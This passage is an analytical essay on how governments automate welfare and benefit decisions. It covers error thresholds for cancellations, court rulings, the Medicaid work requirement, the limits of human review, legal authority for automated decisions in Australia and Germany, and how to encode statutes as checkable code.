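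The formula depends only on the ratio of H to C, so officials don't have to put a dollar figure on an eviction, which few would want to do. The threshold is one in three if a wrongful cancellation is twice as bad as a wrongful continuation, and about 2 percent if it is 50 times as bad. For a gun sale, wrongly allowing the transaction is the worse error. If wrongly delaying a buyer costs $200 and the expected harm of a wrongful sale is $19,800, the agency should let a doubtful sale go ahead only when it is more than 99 percent sure that blocking it would be wrong.

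Agencies usually estimate q from past errors, but a coding error makes that estimate unreliable. Suppose the software proposes 10,000 cancellations a month, of which 4 percent are normally wrong, so the agency lets them through. A programmer then adds a rule that counts an exempt housing subsidy as income. The rule now accounts for 500 of the 10,000 cancellations, and 90 percent of those are wrong. The overall error rate rises only to 8.3 percent, still below the threshold, but q for people with housing subsidies jumps to 90 percent. An agency that tracks only the overall rate will keep cancelling, so it needs a separate estimate for each rule and each group the rule treats differently.

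Nobody knows about the error on the day it goes live, but the agency can allow for the possibility. If p is the chance that a new rule is wrong in this way, then q for its cancellations is 0.04(1 − p) + 0.9p, which passes 10 percent once p reaches about 7 percent. Given Colorado's 900 incorrect rules and a Medicaid fault shared by 30 states, 7 percent is not pessimistic for a rule that nobody has compared with the statute. The agency should therefore hold the first batch of cancellations from any new rule. The delay can be short, because an official who checks 20 of them by hand should find about one wrong cancellation if the rule is correct and about 18 if it has this error.

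### What American courts have required

The US Supreme Court faced the same choice in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City was stopping welfare payments before offering recipients a full hearing. The Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process required the hearing to come first, because recipients might have nothing else to live on while they waited. It accepted that the government would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but gave that cost (C) much less weight than the harm of cutting off people who were eligible (H).

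Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that governments would respond by investigating applicants more thoroughly before granting anything, so needy people would wait longer for their first payment. Any default that makes payments hard to stop carries this risk, which is a reason to choose the safe state for granting payments together with the safe state for stopping them.

Six years later, the Court reached the opposite result in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability insurance payments on the basis of medical reports and a questionnaire. The Court weighed the person's interest in the payments, the risk of error and how much extra procedures would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those procedures. It decided that the government did not have to hold a hearing before stopping payments, because disability insurance does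 not depend on financial need, the decisions rest largely on written medical evidence, and a person who wins an appeal receives back pay.

Those reasons are based on an average recipient. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession after the payments stopped. Back pay does not reverse those losses, and appeals were then taking more than a year.

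The parties also disagreed about q. The share of decisions that officials reversed ranged from 3.3 percent to 58.6 percent, depending on which cases the parties included. The low figure counts everyone who didn't appeal as correctly treated, and the high one, like Michigan's figure for appeals, leaves those people out. If the threshold were 10 percent, the choice of denominator would determine whether q was above or below it.

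Legislators and agencies have often provided more protection than due process requires. Medicaid recipients who request a hearing before a cut takes effect can generally keep their coverage until the decision, although the state may try to recover the cost if they lose. In the 1980s Congress gave people in Eldridge's position a similar option. But these protections work only for people who open the letter, understand it and act within days, and the prospect of a debt may deter some who would have won. An agency could instead program its system to continue payment automatically whenever someone disputes a cut in any way, including by phone.

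### Software that may approve but not refuse

If wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful approvals, refusals and approvals can follow different processes. Under one-sided automation, software may approve a case by itself, but only a person may refuse it. California has applied this idea to health insurance since 2025. An insurer's software can approve treatment, but only a physician or another qualified professional may deny it as medically unnecessary.

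Automatic Medicaid renewal, the step in which the household error arose, follows a weaker form of the idea. States may use data alone to renew coverage, but not to end it. For the new work requirement, CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) requires states to give people a chance to dispute the information and supply their own before refusing them coverage. But if a person doesn't respond by the deadline in the state's letter, software can refuse coverage without an official's judgement.

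Automating only approvals doesn't prevent wrongful ones, and a single faulty rule can produce thousands of them. It also favors people whose lives are well recorded in databases. A warehouse worker on a payroll gets an instant approval, while someone who cleans houses for cash has to fill out a form. The cleaner is just as entitled but has to do more to prove it, and so has more chances to fail.

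### Medicaid's work requirement when the data show nothing

That difference will soon matter for about 20 million people. A July 2025 law requires most adults covered by the Medicaid expansion to show, for example, that they work, volunteer or attend a work program for at least 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month. It exempts many groups, including parents of young children and people who are "medically frail". States must apply the requirement from January 1, 2027, and CMS (2026) has told them to renew coverage for most of this group every six months instead of every year.

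Under CMS's rule, a state must first search all the reliable information available to it, including 12 months of medical claims and the files of other benefit programs. It may not limit the search to working hours. If the hours it used last time no longer appear in the wage data, it must look for schooling, sufficient income and every applicable exemption before it contacts the person.

If the search fails, the state sends a "notice of noncompliance", and the person has 30 days from receiving it to respond. The name is misleading, because CMS explains that the notice is a request for information and that the state has not yet decided anything. People already enrolled keep their coverage during the 30 days, while applicants wait without it. If no satisfactory answer arrives, the state must check whether the person qualifies for Medicaid on another ground, and if not, deny the application or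 end the coverage. The person can ask for a hearing. The safe state for an enrolled person is therefore to continue coverage, but only for a limited time, after which the default is to end it.

A default that expires is defensible, because otherwise anyone could keep coverage forever by ignoring letters. Whether this one expires too soon depends on how many of the people who don't respond are still eligible, and CMS's own projections suggest that many are. CMS expects states to be unable to verify 8 million people from data. It projects that 12 percent of those who have to comply will lose coverage because they don't, and that 7 percent of those who do comply or qualify for an exception will lose it over paperwork. Together, these losses come to about 15 percent of the expansion group, and roughly four in ten of the people removed would have met the requirement or been exempt from it.

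That puts q at about 40 percent. Medicaid spends around $200 billion a year on this group, or $10,000 a person, so two more months of coverage cost about $1,700. At those figures, stopping first is the better choice only if wrongly losing health insurance does less than about $2,500 worth of harm. The harm is plainly greater for someone on insulin or in cancer treatment. Reinstatement may not repair the damage either, because the 2025 law also reduced how far back Medicaid will pay this group's bills, from three months before an application to one.

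The 40 percent is a projection that averages over people in very different positions, including both those who tell the state they did not work and those who never received the letter. The rule also groups different cases together, counting a state as "unable to verify" someone whether its databases return nothing or show too few hours. Evidence of 50 hours is some reason to think that the person fell short, but an empty result is no such reason for someone who looks after disabled parents at home, because no database records that work. CMS acknowledges that such a person is also unlikely to have documents. A state could reasonably send both people the same notice, but it should be much slower to cut off the caregiver.

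The rule contains a better design for some sick applicants. If a state has no medical records for an applicant, it can enroll the person as medically frail based on a statement made under penalty of perjury, and check again at a later renewal. By then the person will normally have used the coverage to see doctors, and the resulting claims will confirm or undermine the statement. The check may still miss someone who is ill but has not managed to get treatment.

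States have had trouble turning all this into software. Nebraska, which started on May 1, 2026, compiled a nearly 300-page index of diagnosis and procedure codes to identify exempt people, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Arizona's Medicaid agency had already spent nearly a year on implementation when the federal rule appeared in June, according to the declarations in *Massachusetts v. Oz* (2026). Experts and advocates interviewed for *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026) thought the rule upended months of such work.

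One provision has already changed again. CMS had required people with serious conditions to show that their conditions also impaired their ability to meet the work requirement, a test that is not in the statute. On October 29 a federal judge blocked the test for the states that had sued, partly because they would have had to make costly changes to their verification systems. ABC News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026) reports that the judge left other limits in place, including one that lets people vouch for their own frailty only once in each continuous period of enrollment.

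On November 13, CMS offered states a temporary default for the whole program. Through June 30, 2027, a state may assess everyone against the work requirement without denying or ending coverage for otherwise eligible people solely because they fail it. KFF expects this to protect many people who would have lost coverage because they could not navigate the process (*CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements*, 2026). States have until December 11 to decide. By late November, about a dozen had said they would use the extra time, while Iowa planned to start on December 1 without it (ABC News, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*, 2026).

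A state that accepts the offer will have a list of people its software would have cut off but didn't, which agencies rarely have. Officials could phone a random sample of a few hundred and find out how many met the requirement. They could then use a measured q instead of a projected one for each exemption and each data source before anyone lost coverage.

### The case for stopping sooner

Continuing to pay is expensive at this scale. CMS projects that the work requirement will reduce federal Medicaid spending by $350.3 billion over ten years and state spending by $41.6 billion. Supporters also argue that benefits should go only to people who meet the conditions Congress set, and paying people whether or not they meet those conditions in effect repeals them.

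CMS calculates the savings by multiplying the number of people who lose coverage by their average cost. If four in ten of those people qualify, around $140 billion of the federal savings comes from not covering people the law was meant to cover.

A better argument is based on how people who are not entitled to benefits behave. CMS notes that people who are enrolled fraudulently are unlikely to answer requests for documents, so silence is some evidence that a person is not entitled. Once people learn that silence or an automatic appeal keeps the money coming, more people who are not entitled will try it, and q, the share of proposed cancellations that are wrong, will fall. An agency can respond by limiting how long and how often a person may benefit from the doubt, as the rule on medical frailty does, without giving up the default for everyone.

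Legislators can also change what an agency gains by refusing. The federal government has always paid the full cost of food benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps). Under the 2025 law, states will start sharing that cost in October 2027. Each state's share will depend on its payment error rate, which is the proportion of benefit money paid in the wrong amount.

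| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6 percent | 0 |
| 6 to below 8 percent | 5 percent |
| 8 to below 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 percent or more | 15 percent |

The concern behind the law is legitimate. The national error rate was nearly 11 percent in fiscal year 2024, and a state with no stake in the benefits it handed out had too little reason to get the amounts right. The rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments, but it covers only people who are receiving benefits. If a state wrongly refuses a family or closes its case, the mistake goes into a separate measure that does not affect the state's share.

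A state that issues $1 billion a year in benefits pays $100 million if its error rate is 9.9 percent and $150 million if it is 10 percent. Its officials now have a strong reason to demand another document from anyone whose income is hard to verify, and if that person gives up, the error rate may fall. In the formula, the law has raised the state's own C and left its H at zero. Counting wrongful refusals in the error rate would remove much of the distortion.

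It is too early to know what the cost-sharing will do, but the new SNAP work rules show how fast enrollment in a program can fall. ABC News reports that participation fell by 14 percent between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than the Congressional Budget Office had expected, and by about half in Arizona. Arizona officials attributed the drop there to the state's difficulty implementing the new requirements.

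### What a human reviewer adds

The formula so far assumes that review always reaches the correct decision. If reviewers catch only a fraction d of wrongful cancellations, the agency should hold a case when q > C / (C + dH). With the earlier figures, the threshold is 10 percent if reviewers catch every error, 18 percent if they catch half, and 53 percent if they catch one in ten. A reviewer who approves nearly everything adds a delay and an official's signature but prevents few wrongful cancellations.

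In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Worse, Green argues, having a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts blame from those who chose it to those who operate it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say on the system.

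Later experiments only partly support this conclusion. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but people who defer equally to both can still approve a wrong cancellation. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the Dutch government had just been through a scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit decisions.

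In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a computed risk score, and for a time a technical glitch produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had their own information, including what the caller had told them.

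Human review seems to help when the official can judge the case better than the software. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to do better than either where people were the better judges. An official who sees only the software's summary can hardly judge better than the software, but one who phones the claimant, reads the statute and looks at the payslips often can. The agency can measure d, the share of errors that officials catch, by slipping a few cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many come back corrected.

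If an official spent half an hour on such a review for each of the 8 million people whom states cannot verify from data, the work would take 4 million hours, or about 2,500 full-time staff working 1,600 hours a year. At the $87.52 an hour that CMS assumes for a business operations specialist, it would cost $350 million a year, about 1 percent of the projected federal saving. Two minutes a case would need fewer than 170 staff, which gives a manager under budget pressure a reason to shorten the reviews. Half an hour is a guess, and with renewals twice a year the number of cases could be higher.

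The queue for review may be a bigger obstacle than money. If the software refers 1,200 cases a week and officials can review 1,000, then after a year each new case waits more than ten weeks. Longer waits raise C. In the earlier example, a review that takes six months instead of two raises the threshold from 10 percent to 25 percent, so an understaffed agency following the formula would cancel more people's benefits without review. It would be better to cap the software's proposed cancellations each week at the number officials can properly review, starting with the largest suspected overpayments.

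## Deciding which provisions a machine may apply

Reviewers have more time for hard cases if software settles the easy ones. To separate the two, someone has to go through the statute before coding starts and determine, for each provision, whether software may decide the matter, prepare it for an official or only pass it on. The choice depends on legal authority as well as accuracy. In Australia and Germany, software may not make a statutory decision by itself unless legislation permits it.

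### A procedure for sorting

The thing to sort is a single test or power, because one sentence of a statute often contains several. Consider an invented winter heating grant:

1. The agency must pay $600 to anyone who, on 1 June, was at least 70 and was receiving the age pension.
2. The person must have spent at least $300 on heating fuel between 1 June and 31 August.
3. The person must claim by 30 September, unless they had a reasonable excuse for claiming later.
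4. The agency may increase the grant by up to $400.

For each test, a lawyer can ask whether two careful officials with the same file could disagree without either making a mistake about the facts. They could disagree about whether two weeks in hospital excuse a claim that arrived nine days late, but not about whether someone born in March 1950 had turned 70 by 1 June 2026.

If there is no room for disagreement, the test is fixed, and the lawyer asks whether the agency already holds a reliable record of the fact. The agency has ages and pension payments on file, but not fuel purchases. The record has to show the exact fact the test depends on, which Robodebt's annual income figures did not.

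If there is room for disagreement, the lawyer asks what is left to decide once everyone agrees on the person's circumstances and whether they meet the standard. If the provision calls only for an evaluative judgement, nothing is left to decide, because a person with a reasonable excuse who passes the other tests must get the grant. A discretion still leaves a choice, as in rule 4, which doesn't specify who should get the extra money. The word "may" usually signals a discretion, but courts have sometimes read it as imposing a duty. A provision that says "must" can also require a judgement, as in "must pay if satisfied that payment is appropriate".

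| Kind of provision | In the heating grant | What software may do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test on a recorded fact | Age, pension, date of claim | Decide |
| Fixed test on a fact that needs evidence | $300 spent on fuel | Collect and add up receipts, approve clear ones, and prepare doubtful ones for an official |
| Evaluative judgement | Reasonable excuse | Prepare: notice that the claim is late, ask why and gather the documents |
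| Discretion | Up to $400 more | Ask whether the person wants more, and route the answer to an official |

Software should do less when a provision gives an official discretion than when it calls for an evaluative judgement, because an official exercising discretion also chooses which considerations matter. A summary that lists income and savings but omits a damp bedroom takes part of that choice away from the official.

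Each claim then gets the strictest treatment required by any provision it reaches. A 74-year-old pensioner who claims on 12 September with $420 of clear receipts needs no excuse for lateness, so software can grant the $600 by itself. If the same person claims on 9 October after a stay in hospital, software can calculate that the claim is nine days late and attach the hospital's letter, but an official has to decide whether the excuse is reasonable.

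The claim form also has to ask about the extra $400. Otherwise few requests will reach an official, and the agency will in effect have a rule against paying it.

Software can still settle most claims when provisions are sorted this way. Suppose 50,000 people claim. Officials spend ten minutes on each of 5,000 claims with doubtful receipts, half an hour on each of 1,000 late claims, and half an hour on each of 2,000 requests for more money. That takes about 2,300 hours, or a year's work for one and a half full-time staff, and software settles at least 42,000 claims without an official. The agency has to repeat the sorting whenever lawmakers amend the statute, because changing a single "must" to "may" turns a fixed consequence into a discretionary one.

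### Permission to automate

In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel drafts the federal government's bills. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), updated in March, says that software needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. The authorising provision must set out which decisions it covers. The note is a starting point for departments, not a statement of official policy, but it describes what a department will have to justify.

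*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 Federal Court of Australia case, shows what can happen without clear authority. A taxpayer received a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to accept a lump sum of about $839,000, including interest, as full payment. The taxpayer paid, but the office later demanded more interest. The court held by two to one that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the taxpayer bore the cost of the error.

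Legislation often expressly authorises automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of federal primary legislation that do so, but noted that they were inconsistent and that some contained no safeguards. Since 2001, social security law has had a provision covering any decision the head of the department may make. That provision was in force throughout the unlawful Robodebt scheme, so authority to use a computer does not make the rule it applies lawful.

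The drafting guidance also requires the legislation to identify, by position or title, a natural person with ultimate responsibility. Usually the act treats the software's decision as a decision by that person, such as the head of the department, although the guidance also allows the agency itself to take this role if it is a separate legal entity. Either way, a person who disputes the decision can hold that official or agency responsible. But the head of a department will never see most of the cases, so naming one does not replace review.

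The guidance adds scrutiny to automated decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement, but does not forbid them. Examples include deciding whether to grant a licence, or whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts. A department that wants to automate such a decision should first get advice from the Attorney-General's Department. Senate committees will then consider whether the software could inflexibly apply preset criteria where officials should decide each case on its merits.

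German law is stricter. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has such a margin where the law gives it the final say on applying a standard, as with some examination grades. For most vague standards, German courts decide for themselves whether the authority applied them correctly. If "reasonable excuse" were one of these standards, section 35a would bar software from deciding on the extra $400 but, read literally, not from judging excuses.

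Section 35a also doesn't govern most German welfare benefits. A parallel provision in the Social Code lets software decide unless something about the case is a reason for an official to handle it. Under both laws, an authority that automates decisions must consider significant facts a person reports that the automatic process would miss. A claim form with only tick boxes would make that duty hard to meet, so the heating grant's form needs a free-text box, and an official needs to read what people write in it.

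### When a guideline becomes a rule

Lawyers in Britain and Australia say an agency fetters its discretion when it applies a fixed rule where the law demands a fresh choice. Agencies may still have policies. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the Board had discretion to subsidise new industrial equipment, and its policy was to refuse items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the Board's refusal to subsidise them. It held that an authority that handles many applications may adopt a policy precise enough to resemble a rule, provided it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

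A program that compares each price with £25 applies the same policy but cannot consider an argument for an exception. Encoding a lawful guideline can therefore make it unlawful, even if its wording and figures stay the same. To avoid this, the agency has to let applicants argue for an exception and send their arguments to an official who can grant one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 guide likewise warns agencies against letting an automated system fetter a decision-maker's discretion.

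Suppose the heating agency tells officials to accept any hospital stay that covers the deadline as a reasonable excuse. Software could apply that guideline through one-sided automation, approving those claims and sending every other excuse to an official. The Attorney-General's Department gives a similar example from drone regulation, where low-risk applications for noise certificates can get automatic approval. The software still needs legal authority, because it makes a decision that the statute assigns to someone else, but it avoids the main harm of fettering, which is that a claimant's argument goes unheard.

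American law gives agencies more freedom to turn a guideline into a rule. The Social Security Administration decides many disability claims with a grid that directs a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" based on physical ability, age, education and work experience. The Supreme Court upheld the grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), although the statute calls for individual decisions. The agency had adopted the grid as a regulation, and claimants could still argue that it did not apply to them.

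Under a US statute, the Bureau of Prisons "may" shorten the sentence of a nonviolent prisoner who completes drug treatment. The Bureau excluded every prisoner whose current offence had involved a gun. In *Lopez v. Davis* (2001), the US Supreme Court allowed this because an agency may settle a general question once, by regulation, unless Congress has clearly forbidden it. An Australian court would be much more likely to ask whether anyone had considered the individual prisoner.

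### Whether code can hold legal meaning

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which became the standard example of law as code. They translated much of the 1981 act into if-then rules that a computer could chain together. Under one rule, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect and a parent was a citizen or settled there at the time of the birth. To establish that the parent was a citizen, the program applies the citizenship rules to them too. It can answer a question about a particular person and list the rules it used.

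The program could prompt its user to decide whether phrases in the act such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse" applied. The heating grant divides the work in roughly the same way. Software identifies the excuse as the only open question, and an official judges it.

Some of the program's logic would be dangerous in a benefits office. The act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom meets the conditions for citizenship "unless the contrary is shown". The program could treat those conditions as met if it failed to prove otherwise, which follows the provision and favours the child. In a benefits system, the same logic would treat an income report still in the post room as one that was never sent, and suspend the claimant.

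The sceptics start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's argument in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have an "open texture", meaning a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover a toy car with an electric motor. Lawmakers can't remove all doubt in advance, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee.

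Open texture affects fixed tests as well as evaluative judgements. Applying the heating grant's $300 threshold takes more than arithmetic when someone submits a receipt for firewood that they also cook with, or an electricity bill that doesn't separate the heater from the fridge. An agency that sorts a provision as fixed is therefore predicting that nearly all cases will fall in the core. Software can add up the receipts, but it needs a "none of these" category that sends the claim to an official. If many claims end up in that category, the agency should sort the provision again.

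Most of this is common ground. Someone who encodes the Nationality Act can accept that legal rules have open texture, and Hart thought that rules settle most ordinary cases. People disagree more sharply about how far agencies should automate the remaining cases.

The American law professor Cary Coglianese argues that existing administrative law can accommodate extensive automation, including machine learning. An agency that fines a company for storing perishable food too warm has to show that its thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. On this view, an agency could similarly justify an algorithm by explaining its goal and showing that it meets the goal at least as well as officials do. Lawmakers might also gain control, because a properly designed program can't drift from the statute in the ways that thousands of officials can.

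The comparison with a thermometer works where someone can check the reading independently. An agency can test software that reads fuel receipts by comparing its totals with totals that people have added up by hand. For "reasonable excuse", the agency can compare the software's answers only with the judgements of officials or courts. There is no correct answer to compare with for the extra $400.

Danielle Citron and Ryan Calo argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that extensive automation undermines the reason for having agencies. Legislatures give agencies broad powers because officials have expertise and can adapt to circumstances nobody foresaw. An agency that hands its judgement to software its staff can't explain or adjust keeps those powers without the expertise and flexibility that justified them. Citron and Calo still accept automation, but they want agencies to use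 it to improve what they can do, not merely to save money.

The two camps disagree about whether an agency may turn guidance about a discretion into a binding rule. Coglianese writes within a legal system that often allows this by regulation, so a published algorithm can look like a more precise version of the disability grid. In Citron and Calo's view, the agency was given the power partly because of the flexibility that such a rule removes. The answer depends partly on the country. An American agency may be able to make the change itself if it does so openly, while an Australian agency usually needs Parliament, or someone Parliament has authorised, to replace the discretion.

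They also differ on what to compare software with. Coglianese compares it with actual officials and cites a study of busy judges in one Social Security office, who granted anywhere from under 10 percent to over 90 percent of disability claims. If a judge who grants 10 percent and one who grants 90 percent decided the same claims, they would disagree on at least 80 percent of them. If each claim has one right answer, at least one judge is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 40 percent. Software that got fewer than 40 percent of the claims wrong would be more accurate than the two judges were on average.

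This calculation works only if each claim has a right answer, so it applies to an evaluative judgement but not to a pure discretion. Two officials who choose different amounts under rule 4 may both have acted lawfully, although it would still be unfair if the amount depended mainly on which official decided the claim. Software that decides claims consistently may still be inaccurate.

### Aged care in Australia

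Australia partly automates decisions about help at home for older people. An assessor asks about a person's health and daily life and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to HelloCare (2025), an algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, and a separate algorithm sets the person's priority.

Guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust the tool's results, as HelloCare also reports, and the tool had buttons for doing so. New directions reversed this when the new aged care law took effect on 1 November 2025. Some people who asked for reassessment because their health had declined then received a lower level of support, which assessors couldn't change, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

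The government defends the Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm by saying that people still supply the judgement. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) quotes the minister, Sam Rae, telling Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input; it relies on assessors" to record their advice first. The department also says the algorithm is a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules, not artificial intelligence.

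If the department is right about the Rules, fettering is probably the wrong complaint. Assessors make evaluative judgements when they answer the tool's questions, but a fixed test now converts those answers into a funding level, so there is no discretion at that step for software to fetter. Critics are really objecting to the decision to remove professional judgement, which even a perfectly faithful program would carry out.

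Whether removing it was wise depends partly on how accurate the tool is, and nobody has published a reliable estimate. iTnews reports that the department received 834 requests for internal review in the tool's first months, and Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, says requests rose nearly sixfold. That number is small beside the more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, but it excludes people who were unhappy and didn't request a review. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool combines 11 separate assessments, each with its own error rate, and may systematically give people less than experts would. The same article acknowledges that experts also disagree with one another.

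The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called human oversight essential. The Ombudsman reported on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers produce results. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman couldn't yet tell whether outside experts could reproduce results from it. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong.

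The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement by an independent member of Parliament, describes the government's fix as limited to cases that are "clearly incorrect". If "incorrect" means that someone misapplied the Rules, the fix won't help people who get too little care even when the Rules are applied correctly.

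The Senate has passed a bill that would require the tool to support assessors' professional judgement and not replace it. The House of Representatives had not passed the bill when iTnews reported on it in July. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee again called in November for legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. EconoTimes reports that the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027 and an independent review of the algorithms to report in the first half of that year.

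### Disability support and the proposed framework

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which had 774,456 participants in March 2026, is moving in the same direction. On 19 August, Parliament passed a bill to slow the growth of the scheme's costs, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the bill allows automated decisions, with protections, from the seventh day after it became law, 27 August.

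The bill is unusually direct about letting computers exercise judgement. In July, iTnews reported that it would allow computer systems to make "evaluative determinations", a term the bill defined to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the safeguards were too weak and that automated decisions would be harder to review. The Senate's changes in August covered fraud, debts and plan reassessments, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists none on automation.

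Express authority of this kind can provide a legal basis for a machine to decide, but it doesn't make the decision suitable for one. Under the new law, the agency that runs the scheme can suspend a participant's plan after reasonable attempts to contact them, and can revoke the plan if there is no contact within 90 days. Counting the days is a fixed test, but deciding whether the attempts were reasonable requires judgement and might depend on whether the person can use a phone. Software that treated three unanswered calls as reasonable attempts would not account for this, even if the law authorised it to decide.

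Georgia van Toorn, an NDIS expert quoted in the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026), argues that such systems should "augment professional expertise" and adapt to individual circumstances. Van Toorn also wants the algorithm, its classification rules and its training data open to scrutiny. Few agencies are close to that level of openness. According to iTnews, Australia's information regulator found in January 2026 that only 4 of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so.

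The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to monitor and audit it. The Attorney-General's Department was already developing the framework in November 2024. In July 2026 the government again gave the Attorney-General the task, this time as one of five AI safety priorities. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* later reported that the government had still not committed to safeguards. This overlooks the July announcement, although an announcement doesn't give anyone a right to have a decision reviewed.

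Chaney introduced a private member's bill on 7 September to create the framework directly. It would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, give people a fast right to review, and ensure that officials can oversee and override high-risk decisions. According to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would also prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. This restriction is closer to section 35a than to current Australian practice. The bill would also apply to automation that other laws authorise, so the exceptions could determine whether the NDIS's evaluative determinations could be automated. In late November, OPAX still recorded no progress on the bill since its introduction.

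## Writing rules so that the code can be checked against the law

Once an agency knows which provisions its software may apply, someone has to write them as code, preferably in a form that a lawyer can compare with the statute rule by rule. Suppose lawmakers add two rules to the heating grant:

5. The agency must not pay the grant to a person who lives in a care home.
6. Rule 5 does not apply to a resident who pays for their own heating.

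The general rule now has an exception, which has its own exception. This pattern is very common in tax and benefits law, and it causes much of the difficulty in encoding that law.

### Before anyone writes code

The team first identifies the version of the law that governs the event, which may differ from the version in force when the program runs. If rules 5 and 6 take effect on 1 January 2027, a late claim for the winter of 2026 still falls under the old text, even if an official accepts the excuse in February. The code therefore has to hold both versions and choose between them based on the winter the person is claiming for.

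Collecting the text can be a large job. A French team had to assemble 106 pages of law to encode the country's housing benefit. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022), by a member of the team, reports that an executive order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and that a table of parameters was missing. A program that followed the order exactly would have used nearly eight times the correct amount. The government corrected both errors in July 2022.

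Next, the team lists every term, condition, exception, date and cross-reference, which reveals gaps in the text. Rule 5 has no date on which the person must be living in the home. Rule 6 doesn't make clear whether residents pay for their own heating if the home adds a fixed energy charge to everyone's monthly fee.

Even a word like "year" needs an entry. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts profit on the sale of a main home if the seller owned and lived in it for a total of at least two of the last five years. To encode this section in *Catala* (2021), Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko had to find the regulation that defines a year as 365 days and establish that the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap. Boundaries are also easy to get wrong. The simplified code on Merigoux's 2022 slides requires more than two years, but the statute requires "2 years or more", so someone with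 exactly two years would lose the exemption. The full version later in the slides has the correct boundary.

Each gap needs a decision by someone with legal authority, and the team should record it. For the missing date in rule 5, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Words | "lives in a care home" (rule 5) |
| Question | On which date? |
| Reading chosen | On 1 June |
| Other reading | On any day from 1 June to 31 August |
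| Reason | Rule 1 tests age and pension on 1 June |
| People affected | Those who move into a home between 2 June and 31 August |
| Decided by | Head of the legal branch, 14 January 2027 |

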